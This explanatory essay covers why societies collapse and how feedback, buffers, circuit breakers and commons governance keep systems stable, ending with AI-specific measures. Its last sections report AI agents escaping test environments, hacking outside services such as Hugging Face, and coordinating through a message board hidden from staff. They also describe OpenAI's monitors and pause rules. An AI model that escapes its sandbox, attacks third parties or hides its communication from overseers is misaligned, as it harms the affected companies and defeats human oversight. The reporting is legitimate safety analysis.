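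Rome's early conquests paid for themselves. After seizing the Macedonian treasury in 167 BC, the state stopped collecting direct taxes from its citizens in Italy. But a larger empire needed more soldiers and administrators, and Rome had already conquered its richest neighbours. Later wars, such as those against the Germanic tribes, cost more than they brought in. Emperors covered the gap by putting less silver in the coins, which were only a few per cent silver by about AD 270. Their successors enlarged the army and the civil service and raised taxes to pay for them. The western government kept losing territory and the revenue from it until a general deposed the last emperor in Italy in 476.

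This account explains why an invasion could do more damage in AD 400 than in AD 100. It explains less well why the eastern half of the empire, which had similar laws, taxes and officials, lasted until 1453. The east was richer and easier to defend, so wealth and geography must have mattered too. Adding officials can also benefit a society despite diminishing returns, because a tenth official may achieve less than the ninth but still more than he costs.

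Nobody has measured when Rome's returns turned negative, and Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, concede that evidence on how complexity changes over time is scarce in general. They built a model to show what Tainter's theory implies. Random links connect 400 people, who all start as workers and live off a resource that is usually plentiful but sometimes falls sharply. Whenever output per person drops below 1, the society turns a well-connected worker into an administrator. Administrators produce nothing themselves, but they make the workers linked to them more productive as a group. Total output is

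E = R(L + C^φ),

where R is the state of the resource (at most 1), L is the number of workers with no link to an administrator, C is the number with one, and φ measures how much coordination helps. The table applies the paper's approximate formula, with φ = 1.05 and a 5 per cent chance that any two people are linked.

| Administrators | Output per person when R = 1 | Chance of a shortage at each step |
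|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 10 | 1.09 | 28% |
| 35 | 1.16 | 10% |
| 70 | 1.09 | 26% |
| 120 | 0.93 | 100% |
| 200 | 0.65 | 100% |

The first administrators raise output a great deal, and it peaks when there are about 35 of them. Even then, a shortage occurs at one step in ten, and the society can respond only by adding another administrator. Beyond about 100 administrators, output is too low to prevent a shortage even when the resource is at its best, so the society adds another administrator at every step until nobody is left to work.

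More effective coordination can prevent this. If φ is 1.18, a value that Schunck and colleagues also try, then with 35 administrators, shortages occur at only about four steps in a million. Movement between the two roles also prevents total collapse if, on average, more than one of the 400 people changes role at each step. But in the example with the most movement, just over half the people end up as administrators, and the society produces about half the energy it needs. This counts as survival in the model because some people are still working.

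The collapse in Schunck and colleagues' model also depends on the assumption that shortages add administrators and never remove them. They took this assumption from Tainter, who found that past societies rarely simplified themselves to solve a problem. He later described an exception, the seventh-century Byzantine Empire, which lost its richest provinces and survived by running a simpler, cheaper government.

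### Hardship, rival elites and an indebted state

Structural-demographic theory, which Jack Goldstone proposed and Peter Turchin developed, locates a society's weakness in the relations between its population, elites and state. When wages lag behind the rest of the economy, employers and landowners keep the difference, and the rewards draw more people into the elite. Eventually more people want to be ministers, judges and generals than there are posts, and some of those who miss out lead the discontented poor against the government. If the government is also in debt and distrusted, it is less able to respond.

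Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, measure political stress by multiplying three quantities:

hardship = (1/w) × urban share of the population × share aged 20 to 29

elite competition = (1/ε) × (e/s)

state distress = (debt/GDP) × share of people who distrust the government

Here w is the typical wage and ε is the average elite income, both relative to output per person. e is the elite's share of the population, and s is the number of government jobs per person. The elites divide the output that workers do not receive.

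If half the population works and w falls from 1 to 0.8, the workers' share of output drops from 50 to 40 per cent and hardship rises by a quarter. But elite competition falls by a sixth, because the same number of elites share a larger surplus, so total stress rises by only 4 per cent. If the elite then doubles over the next few decades, competition reaches 3.3 times its original level. If debt and distrust also rise by half each, total stress reaches 9.4 times its original level, although none of the underlying quantities has more than doubled. Restoring wages at that point would reduce total stress only to 9.0 times its original level, because the larger elite would have less to share. This fits Turchin and Korotayev's claim that better living standards do not end a period of instability until the excess of elites has also shrunk.

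In 2010 Turchin forecast in *Nature* that the next decade would probably bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe. To test the forecast, Turchin and Korotayev counted riots and peaceful anti-government demonstrations up to 2018. Both had fallen to low levels in the United States and Britain by 2010, and then rose about tenfold. France, Italy and Spain followed a similar pattern.

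Turchin deserves credit for predicting a rise when the trend was downward. But he did not predict how large the rise would be, and a tenfold increase is easier to reach from a very low starting point. Turchin was also evaluating his own forecast, together with Korotayev. They checked their event counts against a second database, but only up to 2010, which leaves out the decade in question. The detailed American model appeared in 2013 and the British one in 2017, when most of the decade was over.

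The timing raises another doubt, because unrest had peaked in different decades in the five countries but rose in all of them together after 2010. This could point to a common cause such as the financial crisis or social media. A better test would check whether countries with low stress scores stayed calmer than those with high scores. The unrest also did not amount to collapse. In the United States, riots had dominated in the late 1960s, but peaceful demonstrations were five times as common as riots after 2010. Peaceful protest can be a balancing loop that makes a government change course.

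Such tests are rare. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) reviewed 127 works from Turchin's field, which models history mathematically. Structural-demographic theory was the main subject of 35, but only two set out to test it, and one of those was Turchin and Korotayev's. Even in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, which simulated states using the theory, only 30 per cent of them fell to this kind of internal crisis, and neighbours annexed the rest.

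### Kemp's Goliaths

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, who studies global risks at Cambridge, blames collapse mainly on elites. In his account, a small group uses force or stealth to take control of land and public wealth, then uses that wealth to gain more power. This loop makes society more unequal, sets members of the elite against each other and gives everyone else less reason to defend the state. A drought or an invasion that the society could once have survived may then destroy it. According to Noema's *Humanity's Endgame*, Kemp calls such states Goliaths because, like the biblical giant, they look strong but have hidden weaknesses.

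Lawson and Oak reached a similar conclusion in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (2014), using a model in which factions choose between accepting a government and staging a damaging rebellion. In this model, a little discontent is usually harmless but can cause sudden collapse once political inequality has built up, and the state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful. They lacked precise historical data, so they tested the model only by varying its assumptions.

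Kemp's book received good reviews. *Publishers Weekly* called it "brilliant and unnerving", and Ed Simon noted in the *New York Times* that it draws on a huge dataset, whereas Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* used a handful of examples. Andrew Lynch's review in the *Irish Times* was more mixed. He placed the book among attempts at a "great unifying theory", and the headline called it "powerful if uneven".

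Most large states in history were very unequal, including those that lasted for centuries. Inequality may make a state fragile, but something else has to determine when it falls.

Kemp also argues that democratic societies are more resilient. *Quantifying the ‘end of history’ through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* gives this some support. It estimates a median lifetime of 244 years for full democracies and 69 for autocracies. But the margin of error for democracies is 310 years, and the estimates measure how long a type of government lasts, not how long a society avoids collapse.

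### Do states become frail with age?

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), which Kemp also worked on, examines whether older states are more likely to end. It uses survival analysis, which divides the number of states that ended at each age by the number that had reached that age. If states do not become more fragile with age, a state in its 200th year is no more likely to end than a new one.

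Scheffer and colleagues found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first 200 years or so and then levelled off. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that the result held in two databases, one with 324 states from 2000 BC to AD 1800 and the other with 291. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) explains that the pattern differs from human ageing, in which the risk of death keeps doubling every six or seven years. Scheffer and colleagues suggest possible causes, including environmental damage, growing complexity and inequality, but the ages of states alone can't show which is responsible.

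The result is also weaker evidence about collapse than it seems. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) explains that the larger database counts a complete breakdown as the end of a state, but also a coup, a new dynasty or Rome's change from republic to empire. In a BBC article, *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes*, he adds that the trend remained without the changes of dynasty. An earlier study of 42 empires found no ageing effect.

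Missing records could produce part of the trend. If 1,000 states each had a 0.5 per cent chance of ending every year, whatever their age, about 49 would end within ten years. If half of those left too few traces to enter the database, the risk in the first decade would look about half its true level, and older states would seem more likely to end than young ones. The database also includes only states whose institutions could work without a charismatic ruler, which excludes some that failed young. But these omissions should mainly affect the first few decades, so they can't easily explain a rise in risk that lasts two centuries.

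The levelling off may instead reflect differences between states. If some are sturdier than others, the weak ones tend to end first, and the average risk among the survivors can stay flat even while each state's own risk keeps rising with age.

Modern states may not follow the same curve. *The Age of the State and Sociopolitical Destabilization* finds that states more than 200 years old are on average less than a thirtieth as unstable as the youngest. Both findings could be true, since a state can have unrest without ending. But a state's age is a poor guide to how much trouble it is in today.

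### Do setbacks make a population hardier?

Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, studied populations instead of states, using radiocarbon dates from 16 regions covering 30,000 years. Larger populations leave more remains to date, so the number of dates from a period roughly indicates population size. The team counted a downturn whenever this indicator fell clearly below the level predicted by a statistical model of growth. They found 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years.

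Riris and colleagues scored each downturn on how little the index fell and on how fully it recovered by the end. If the index falls from 100 to 60 and returns to 90, the scores are 0.43 and 0.6, where 1 is the best possible. Both scores were higher when downturns were more frequent. Farmers and herders had more downturns than most other groups, so the team suggests that food production made people more vulnerable but also gave them more practice at coping.

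However, the way the study measures frequency could produce this result by itself. The study divides the number of downturns a region has had so far by the length of the current one, then takes the logarithm. Before the logarithm, a region's third downturn counts as 60 per thousand years if it lasts 50 years, but only 6 if it lasts 500. Short downturns also have less time to become deep, so downturns with a high measured frequency will tend to be mild even if nobody learned anything from the earlier ones. Counting the downturns in the thousand years before each new one would be a fairer test.

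The study also left out regions with no reported downturns, and a population that died out could not have another downturn. We therefore can't tell from this sample whether people who suffered repeated downturns did better than people who avoided them.

### Old causes, famous cases and surviving peoples

Roman objects that most explanations of collapse blame problems the society had long faced. Earthquakes had struck Minoan Crete before, Maya cities had long competed with each other, and Rome had fought off many earlier attacks. Societies also build institutions to deal with such problems. Tainter and Turchin partly answer this objection, because the upkeep costs and surplus elites they blame accumulate over time. But sometimes several shocks may have come at once, or the final shock may have been larger than any before it, such as a drought that lasted thirty years instead of one summer.

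The choice of cases also matters, because people write about Rome and the Maya for their dramatic falls and give less attention to places that came through similar trouble. In *Bucking the trend*, Plunkett and Swindles (2022) studied a remote upland site in the north of Ireland where people stayed through the climate swings of the last thousand years. They warn against linking climate to social change just because the dates seem to match.

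*Questioning Collapse* (2009), edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, challenges the idea of collapse. Its fifteen authors respond mainly to Diamond's *Collapse*, which presents past societies as having chosen to fail or succeed. They argue that societies such as the Maya changed their politics, culture or location and carried on, and the book includes photographs of living descendants to support this. Tainter praised the effort to correct Diamond but complained that some of the authors still divided societies into successes and failures, as Diamond had.

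Much of this dispute is about what has to end for a society to count as collapsed. Many of the great southern Maya cities lost their kings and most of their inhabitants in the ninth century, which is a collapse if the word means a rapid loss of organisation and function. But the Maya survived as a people, and millions of people speak Mayan languages today.

Some people may have been better off after a collapse. Tainter saw collapse partly as a way of saving money, since farmers no longer had to support a distant court and army. Kemp and his co-authors, quoted in Resilience, cite a calculation that inequality in the late western Roman Empire was three-quarters of the maximum possible, at which one person would own the entire surplus. *The people's history of collapse*, a favourable review of Kemp, points out that most accounts of collapse rely on records left by emperors, nobles and the literate,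 who had the most to lose.

Graves provide mixed evidence about how ordinary people fared. According to *Urban survival, population dynamics and historical transitions in Thessaloniki (316 BC-AD 1500)*, a 20-year-old in that Greek city could expect to live another 24.4 years in the Hellenistic period and 21.9 under Rome. That fits Kemp's view that empires are bad for ordinary people. But the figure fell from 20.9 years in the late Byzantine period to 12.7 after Byzantine rule ended. Skeletons from a single city are limited evidence, since migration and burial customs also affect whose remains are found there.

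### What carries over to the present

A modern industrial society has a much larger safety margin than Rome ever had, because it produces far more than it needs to survive. If nine people in ten have to farm, a harvest 10 per cent below normal leaves no food for soldiers, officials or builders once the farmers have eaten. A country that needs only one worker in fifty to farm can lose a great deal of its other output before anyone has to go hungry.

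But such a country can use that margin only while its parts keep working together. After Roman rule ended in Gaul, a farmer there could still grow wheat with his own tools and seed. Modern farms need fuel, fertiliser and spare parts from elsewhere, and a city of ten million needs lorries and electricity every day. So the evidence that ordinary people often carried on without their state is much less comforting today.

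Printed knowledge is also more secure than it was in ancient times, because a modern textbook may exist in thousands of copies, whereas many ancient books existed in only a few. But people increasingly store knowledge on devices that are very hard to replace. Girard, Rio and Couillet (2025), in *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth*, explain that digital devices can contain up to 50 chemical elements, and that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips. A society that could no longer make chips would still have its printed books, but it would gradually lose access to knowledge stored only on computers as those computers wore out. AI models would be among the first losses, because they need so many chips to run.

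Most past collapses left people somewhere to go or someone to take over. The eastern Roman Empire outlived the western one, and the Pueblo farmers who left the Four Corners could settle elsewhere. Tainter argued that a modern state can't easily collapse alone, because its neighbours or a larger power would support or absorb it, so a future collapse would have to be global. This is reassuring if one country's government fails, but much less so if something all countries share fails, such as the supply of advanced chips or a widely used AI model, because the potential rescuers would have the same problem.

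Historical evidence is least useful for understanding rapid change. Rome's returns declined over about 400 years, and the rise in risk that Scheffer and colleagues found takes two centuries. None of these records shows what happens when a society reorganises much of its work within ten years. Rapid change leaves less time to notice mistakes, although modern communications let people find and fix them faster than any Roman official could.

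AI could weaken Tainter's mechanism. In Schunck and colleagues' model, society collapses because each new administrator leaves one fewer worker. If software coordinated all 400 people and none of them had to become an administrator, output per person would reach 1.35 in a good year. Shortages would occur at only about one step in a hundred, and adding more software would not reduce the workforce. Complexity would then mainly require electricity, chips and people who can tell when the software is wrong. Roman lists the rising cost of training AI among his examples of diminishing returns, but no past society can show whether the benefits will grow faster than the cost.

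## What keeps a system within bounds

A fast-changing society may be tempted to make up for a late correction with a stronger one, which can make matters worse.

### Correcting too hard, too late

Suppose a country is 1,000 teachers short, and training takes two years. The ministry starts training extra teachers at a yearly rate equal to a share k of the current shortage. If there is a surplus, it trains fewer people than it needs to replace those who leave. If x is the shortage and T is the training time, then

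dx/dt = −k·x(t − T).

The table begins when the first extra teachers qualify. Negative numbers are surpluses.

| Year | k = 1 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | −1,000 | 0 | 640 |
| 4 | −1,000 | −500 | 345 |
| 6 | 1,667 | −167 | 171 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 208 | 82 |
| 10 | −2,600 | 158 | 38 |
| 12 | −778 | −57 | 17 |

With k at 0.5, the ministry seems to have solved the problem in year 2, but two years' worth of trainees are still on their courses. With k at 1, each swing is larger than the last. The gentlest policy looks worst in year 2 but comes closest to zero by year 12.

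*On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions* (Wang, 2014) derives the two boundaries between these patterns. A solution of the form e^(λt) must satisfy λ = −k·e^(−λT). If kT equals π/2, about 1.57, the swings stay the same size and each cycle lasts 4T, so the teachers whom the ministry recruited at the peak of the shortage qualify just as the shortage reaches zero. Above π/2 the swings grow. A return without overshoot requires a real λ, which exists only if kT is at most 1/e, about 0.37. In the table, kT is 2, 1 and 0.36.

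Halving the delay would let the ministry correct twice as hard with the same margin of safety. Variation in the delay is less of a worry. Bernard and Crauste (2014) prove in *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* that if a correction settles when everyone takes two years to train, it also settles when some take one year and others three, as long as the average is still two.

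The ministry could also subtract the trainees already on courses from the shortage before recruiting more. In this model it would then never overshoot, however large k was. In practice it would need to know how many trainees will finish and how many teachers will leave in the meantime.

The equation assumes that the shortage doesn't grow by itself. If a problem grows by itself, a response that depends only on its current size can't contain it, whatever the value of k, once the problem grows by a factor of about 2.7 or more during the delay. A harm that doubles every year grows fourfold in two years, so an agency that takes two years to act would have to anticipate that growth.

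### Having enough different responses

A quick correction also has to be the right one. Suppose a hospital has three emergency procedures and faces four kinds of trouble.

| Disturbance | Start the generator | Call in extra staff | Use paper records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | Normal service | Disruption | Disruption |
| Staff illness | Disruption | Normal service | Disruption |
| Records offline | Disruption | Disruption | Normal service |
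| Unsafe water | Disruption | Disruption | Disruption |

The hospital can't keep its service normal through all four disturbances, however well it chooses its responses. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby generalised this in the 1950s as the law of requisite variety. *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity* (2013) lists a version in which the variety of outcomes can't be less than the variety of disturbances divided by the variety of the regulator's responses. Four disturbances divided by three responses is more than one, so there must be more than one outcome, and the hospital will sometimes get one it doesn't want.

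*What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) points out that the law depends heavily on how people count disturbances. A storm and a fire at a substation count as one disturbance if the hospital's generator deals with both. The hospital also has to know which response fits, a condition that *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) calls requisite knowledge. Staff who mistake a power cut for a fault in the records system will switch to paper records while the ventilators run down their batteries.

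Responses have to match the size of a disturbance as well as its kind. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) argues that Ashby's law leaves this out. It gives the example of the body's defences, which work at several scales, from skin and clotting to immune cells that recognise a single germ. A thousand clinics that can each treat flu have many responses between them, but none on the scale of a national vaccination campaign.

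A slow regulator responds too rarely to keep a fast system within bounds. If a company updates its software daily and the agency that oversees it meets four times a year, each meeting has to deal with about 90 updates. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) counts reaction time and the frequency of intervention as part of requisite variety. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and concludes that people can lose some control to AI far below superhuman ability.

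Instead of matching every update the company makes, the agency could allow only those that pass a fixed test. This would reduce the variety it faces but also slow useful changes. Or it could set limits and have an automatic monitor enforce them between meetings. The monitor would be fast enough, but it might miss a kind of fault that nobody had thought to check for.

### Buffers, redundancy, diversity and modularity

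A buffer works even when nobody knows what caused the problem. A grain reserve helps whether the harvest failed because of drought, disease or war. But the reserve eventually runs out. One equal to three months' consumption covers a 10 per cent shortfall for 30 months, but a 50 per cent shortfall for only six. If farmers need a year to bring in another harvest, the reserve will last long enough in the first case but not in the second. A buffer can also hide the problem while it lasts, as the water in the aquifer did.

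Redundancy means having more than one way to do the same job. The attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed much of the internet's equipment in lower Manhattan, including transatlantic cables under the World Trade Center. They also knocked out a nearby exchange point that, according to Schweitzer and colleagues, had handled 70 per cent of transatlantic traffic. But the disruption was minor, and global routing was back to normal within a few hours, because the network had spare lines and was able to find and use them. Such lines cost money even in years when they aren't needed.

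Backups that share a weakness fail together, so redundancy often needs diversity. Suppose a country's best wheat variety yields 100 units and another yields 90, and each has an independent 1 in 20 chance every year of being wiped out by its own disease. If farmers plant only the best, they lose everything one year in twenty. If they plant half of each, they lose everything only one year in four hundred. But they also lose about half the harvest nearly one year in ten, and give up 5 per cent of it in every good year, which farmers who compete on price will notice.

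A modular system is divided into parts so that damage to one doesn't spread to the others. But links between the parts can also protect them. Suppose ten banks can each absorb a loss of 10, and one of them suffers a loss. The table shows how many banks fail, depending on how many of them share the loss.

| Initial loss | No sharing | Two groups of five | All ten share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
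| 40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 120 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

Full sharing is the safest arrangement for losses up to 100 but the most dangerous for larger ones. Decades of moderate losses would therefore seem to confirm that it is the safest. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) derives the same reversal for banks that lend to each other. Liu and colleagues note more broadly that the networks through which globalisation has brought people new goods and services also let damage spread quickly.

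The best number of links therefore depends on the size of future shocks, which nobody knows. One option is to keep the links in normal times and cut them in an emergency.

### Five seconds in the Flash Crash

A circuit breaker does this automatically. On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling on worries about European debt. Shortly after 2:30 p.m., they fell more than 5 per cent further within minutes. Much of the pressure came from trading in E-mini futures, contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that one fund manager's algorithm sold about 35,000 of these contracts between 2:32 and 2:45. In that time, traders with longer-term reasons to trade sold about 80,000 contracts in all but bought only about 50,000.

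Many investors had left stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. In a falling market these create a reinforcing loop, because each sale lowers the price and sets off more orders. The Chicago exchange's software checked for this, and at 2:45:28 it calculated that the next trades would set off a chain of stop-loss orders and push the price outside a permitted range, so it stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. IFM, a training body for the futures industry, explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange would not carry them out.

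The five-second pause was too short for most people to make a decision, but it was long enough for new orders to arrive. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the two American market regulators, reports that the price rebounded after the pause. The fund manager's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on stopping the original selling. A single case can't show how much of the rebound the pause caused, because a circuit breaker that acts at the bottom of a fall will look effective even if the price was about to turn anyway.

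The pause also covered only one market. At about the same time, buyers disappeared for many shares. About 14 per cent of securities fell at least 10 per cent below their 2:40 price, and some traded for a penny. The New York Stock Exchange had a mechanism for slowing trade in a share, but other exchanges kept trading at full speed. Some traders thought slowing trade made matters worse by sending orders to exchanges with even fewer buyers, while others thought it gave buyers time to come forward. The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because it required a 10 per cent fall, and the Dow Jones index fell about 9 per cent.

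Regulators then closed some of these gaps. The whole market now halts for 15 minutes when it falls 7 per cent and again at 13 per cent, and it closes for the day at 20 per cent. Each share also has its own price limits. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains that trading in a share pauses for five minutes if a quote stays at a limit for 15 seconds.

### How a breaker can speed up selling

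An investor who expects a circuit breaker to halt trading may sell early to avoid being stuck with shares. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) build a model in which this fear pushes the price toward the level that triggers the halt, which they call the magnet effect. E-mini futures data from 2013 to 2020 fit the model, with prices becoming more volatile and trading heavier as the market neared a breaker. But a market that has just fallen 6 per cent is likely to be volatile with or without a breaker, so this pattern alone does not show that the breaker contributed.

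The best-known failure of a stock market circuit breaker was in China, which in January 2016 introduced one that acted after a fall of only 5 per cent. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, it halted trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and made prices slower to adjust to news.

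*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that all four American trading halts in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, appear to have calmed the market without doing harm. The group found no magnet effect, in which prices are drawn towards the threshold for a halt, because the index fell 6.07 per cent on one day without reaching the 7 per cent threshold and 12.18 per cent on another without reaching the 13 per cent threshold. Two near misses are thin evidence, and the group consisted of exchanges and trading firms that were partly judging their own rules. Chen saw no obvious signs in that month's data that the market was malfunctioning, and thinks it would probably have been fine without the halts. Both views are compatible with the halts having made little difference.

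Setting a circuit breaker's trigger further from normal daily price movements should reduce the problem. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests halting trading when volatility, rather than price, reaches a set level.

Automatic trading halts do not remove the cause of a sell-off, which may still be there when trading resumes. On 6 November 2026, South Korea's exchange halted its main market for the tenth time that year (The Korea Times, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026). It also has a milder brake, called a sidecar, that pauses computerised trading for five minutes. In *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, Lee (2026) reports that the sidecar had been used 43 times by late July, compared with 26 during the 2008 financial crisis, and that prices often kept falling until the full halt took effect.

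Part of the cause seems to be leveraged funds, which promise a multiple of a share's daily gain or loss. To deliver this, they must buy after a rise and sell after a fall, which creates another reinforcing loop. *Preying on Leveraged ETFs* (2026) finds that after such funds launched for Samsung and SK Hynix, which made up about half the Korean market, the main index's annualised volatility rose from 19.5 to 86.1 per cent. A trading halt interrupts this loop for a few minutes, but the funds still have to trade before the day ends.

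Circuit breakers also need a safe way to stop the system. Closing a stock exchange for 15 minutes does little harm, but stopping care in an intensive care ward for that long would endanger patients.

### Suppressing one disturbance can amplify another

Even a well-timed correction has a drawback that the teachers' ministry might not notice. Suppose resignations rise and fall with the economy, so the shortage would go through regular cycles if the ministry did nothing. The table shows the size of the swings when the ministry responds, as a percentage of their size when it doesn't.

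| Length of the cycle | k = 0.18 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 79% | 33% |
| 20 years | 124% | 78% |
| 10 years | 136% | 289% |
| 5 years | 108% | 120% |

The stronger response removes two-thirds of the 40-year swing but almost triples the 10-year one, because the shortage that prompted the extra training places has largely passed by the time the new teachers arrive.

Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, found in the 1940s that feedback amplifiers face a trade-off of this kind. Let S(ω) be the ratio in the table, written as a fraction, for a cycle of length 2π/ω. Bode's sensitivity integral is

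∫ ln S(ω) dω = 0,

taken over all frequencies from zero upwards. The logarithm is negative where the correction suppresses a disturbance and positive where it amplifies one, so any suppression requires amplification somewhere else. The control engineer Gunter Stein, in *Respect the Unstable* (2003), compares the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can choose where to put the dirt but can't make it vanish.

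The result holds only if the system responds in proportion to its inputs and settles once the correction is in place, and if the correction fades quickly enough at high frequencies. The training delay ensures the last condition here. If the system would be unstable without correction, the integral is positive, so amplification must outweigh suppression.

Societies meet these conditions only roughly, so the integral can't predict how much a policy will amplify disturbances. But it does give a reason to check what happens outside the range the policy was meant to smooth. The trade-off also applies only to corrections that react to the shortage itself. If the ministry learned of a wave of retirements two years ahead, it could train replacements in time and avoid the trade-off.

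### Commons that people govern themselves

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each one gains the full value of an extra animal but bears only part of the damage. Hardin saw private ownership and government control as the main ways out. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people actually managed shared resources, and in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described communities that had managed pastures, forests and irrigation for centuries with rules they made themselves.

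In 1517, the Swiss village of Törbel ruled that nobody could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Each family's hay limited its herd, and neighbours could easily count the cows. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers who had fought over the best spots began to draw lots for them each September. They then moved one place along every day so that everyone got a turn. A fisher who found somebody else in their spot for the day knew at once who had cheated.

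Ostrom compared lasting arrangements for managing shared resources with fragile and failed ones, and found that the lasting ones tended to share certain features. They had clear boundaries and rules that suited local conditions, and the users could change those rules. The monitors were users themselves or answered to them. Penalties started small and rose with repeated offences, disputes were easy to settle, and governments left people free to organise. Larger systems were organised in several layers. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 later studies and found these principles well supported, although such studies can't easily separate the effect of the rules from the effect of a community getting on well enough to make them.

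Several of these features meet the conditions for good control. Monitors who work beside the offender can respond sooner. A small first penalty avoids overcorrecting if the monitor is mistaken. Local rule-makers can respond in more ways than a distant ministry that applies the same rule to every village.

Ostrom extended this to what she and her husband Vincent called polycentric government, in which several decision-making bodies have overlapping authority. If a city, a region and a national agency can all act on polluted water, one may notice what the others missed. They can try different rules and copy what works, and a bad rule does less damage if it covers only one city. But this duplicates work and sometimes causes confusion over who should act. Companies can also move to wherever the rules are weakest.

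*Revisiting the Commons* (1999), which Ostrom wrote with four colleagues, explains why the lessons of small commons are hard to apply to the whole world. Billions of people can't watch each other as the fishers of Alanya do, and international rules usually bind only the countries that agree to them, so one country can hold up the rest by refusing. A village that ruins its pasture can copy a neighbour or move away, but there is no other atmosphere to learn from or move to. Rapid change adds to the difficulty, because people who adjust their rules by trial and error need conditions to stay stable long enough to see whether the last change worked.

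## Stabilising measures proposed and used for AI

Most of the rules and tools meant to limit AI's effects are only a few years old, and few have been tested in a serious emergency. Some help people notice trouble or respond to it faster. Others help society absorb a shock, and others slow the growth of the underlying pressure.

### Reporting incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. If people are in imminent danger, developers have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report such incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

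SB 53 requires companies to report only a narrow set of incidents. Theft of model files or a loss of control counts only if somebody is injured or killed. Harm from a catastrophe also counts, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its developer counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of such a catastrophe. Companies would not have to report the small harms that Kasirzadeh describes, which build up over years and have many causes.

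The laws also depend on developers noticing what their models have done, because the victims may not notice themselves. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which its models had escaped a misconfigured test environment. Two affected companies learned of this only when Anthropic told them, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报.

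Human influence can decline gradually, without any single event to report. Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures for tracking it, including labour's share of output, which is already a standard statistic, and the share of major company decisions made by AI. The second is much harder to measure, because a manager who approves the software's recommendation in ten seconds has still formally made the decision. Auditors could check how often managers overrule the software and whether they can explain their choices. But if a regulator set a target for how often managers overrule the software, they might do so on trivial matters to improve the figure.

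### OpenAI's pauses and its halt system

Correction can come much faster inside a company. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had worked together for months, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees didn't know about. Separately, OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which the company's own policy called for a pause.

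OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while staff tested the safeguards on smaller ones. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the run. Monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers, so competition could tempt a company to cut it after a year without incidents.

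The new system faced a real case on 20 September, when an agent in training found a gap in its network filters and reached a public chatbot on the internet. 吴 (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, reports that the alarm went off within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, but the run ended only after two and a half hours. That looks much slower than the 30-minute rule allows, although staff may have paused the run earlier or classed the alert as less serious. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now has no live internet access.

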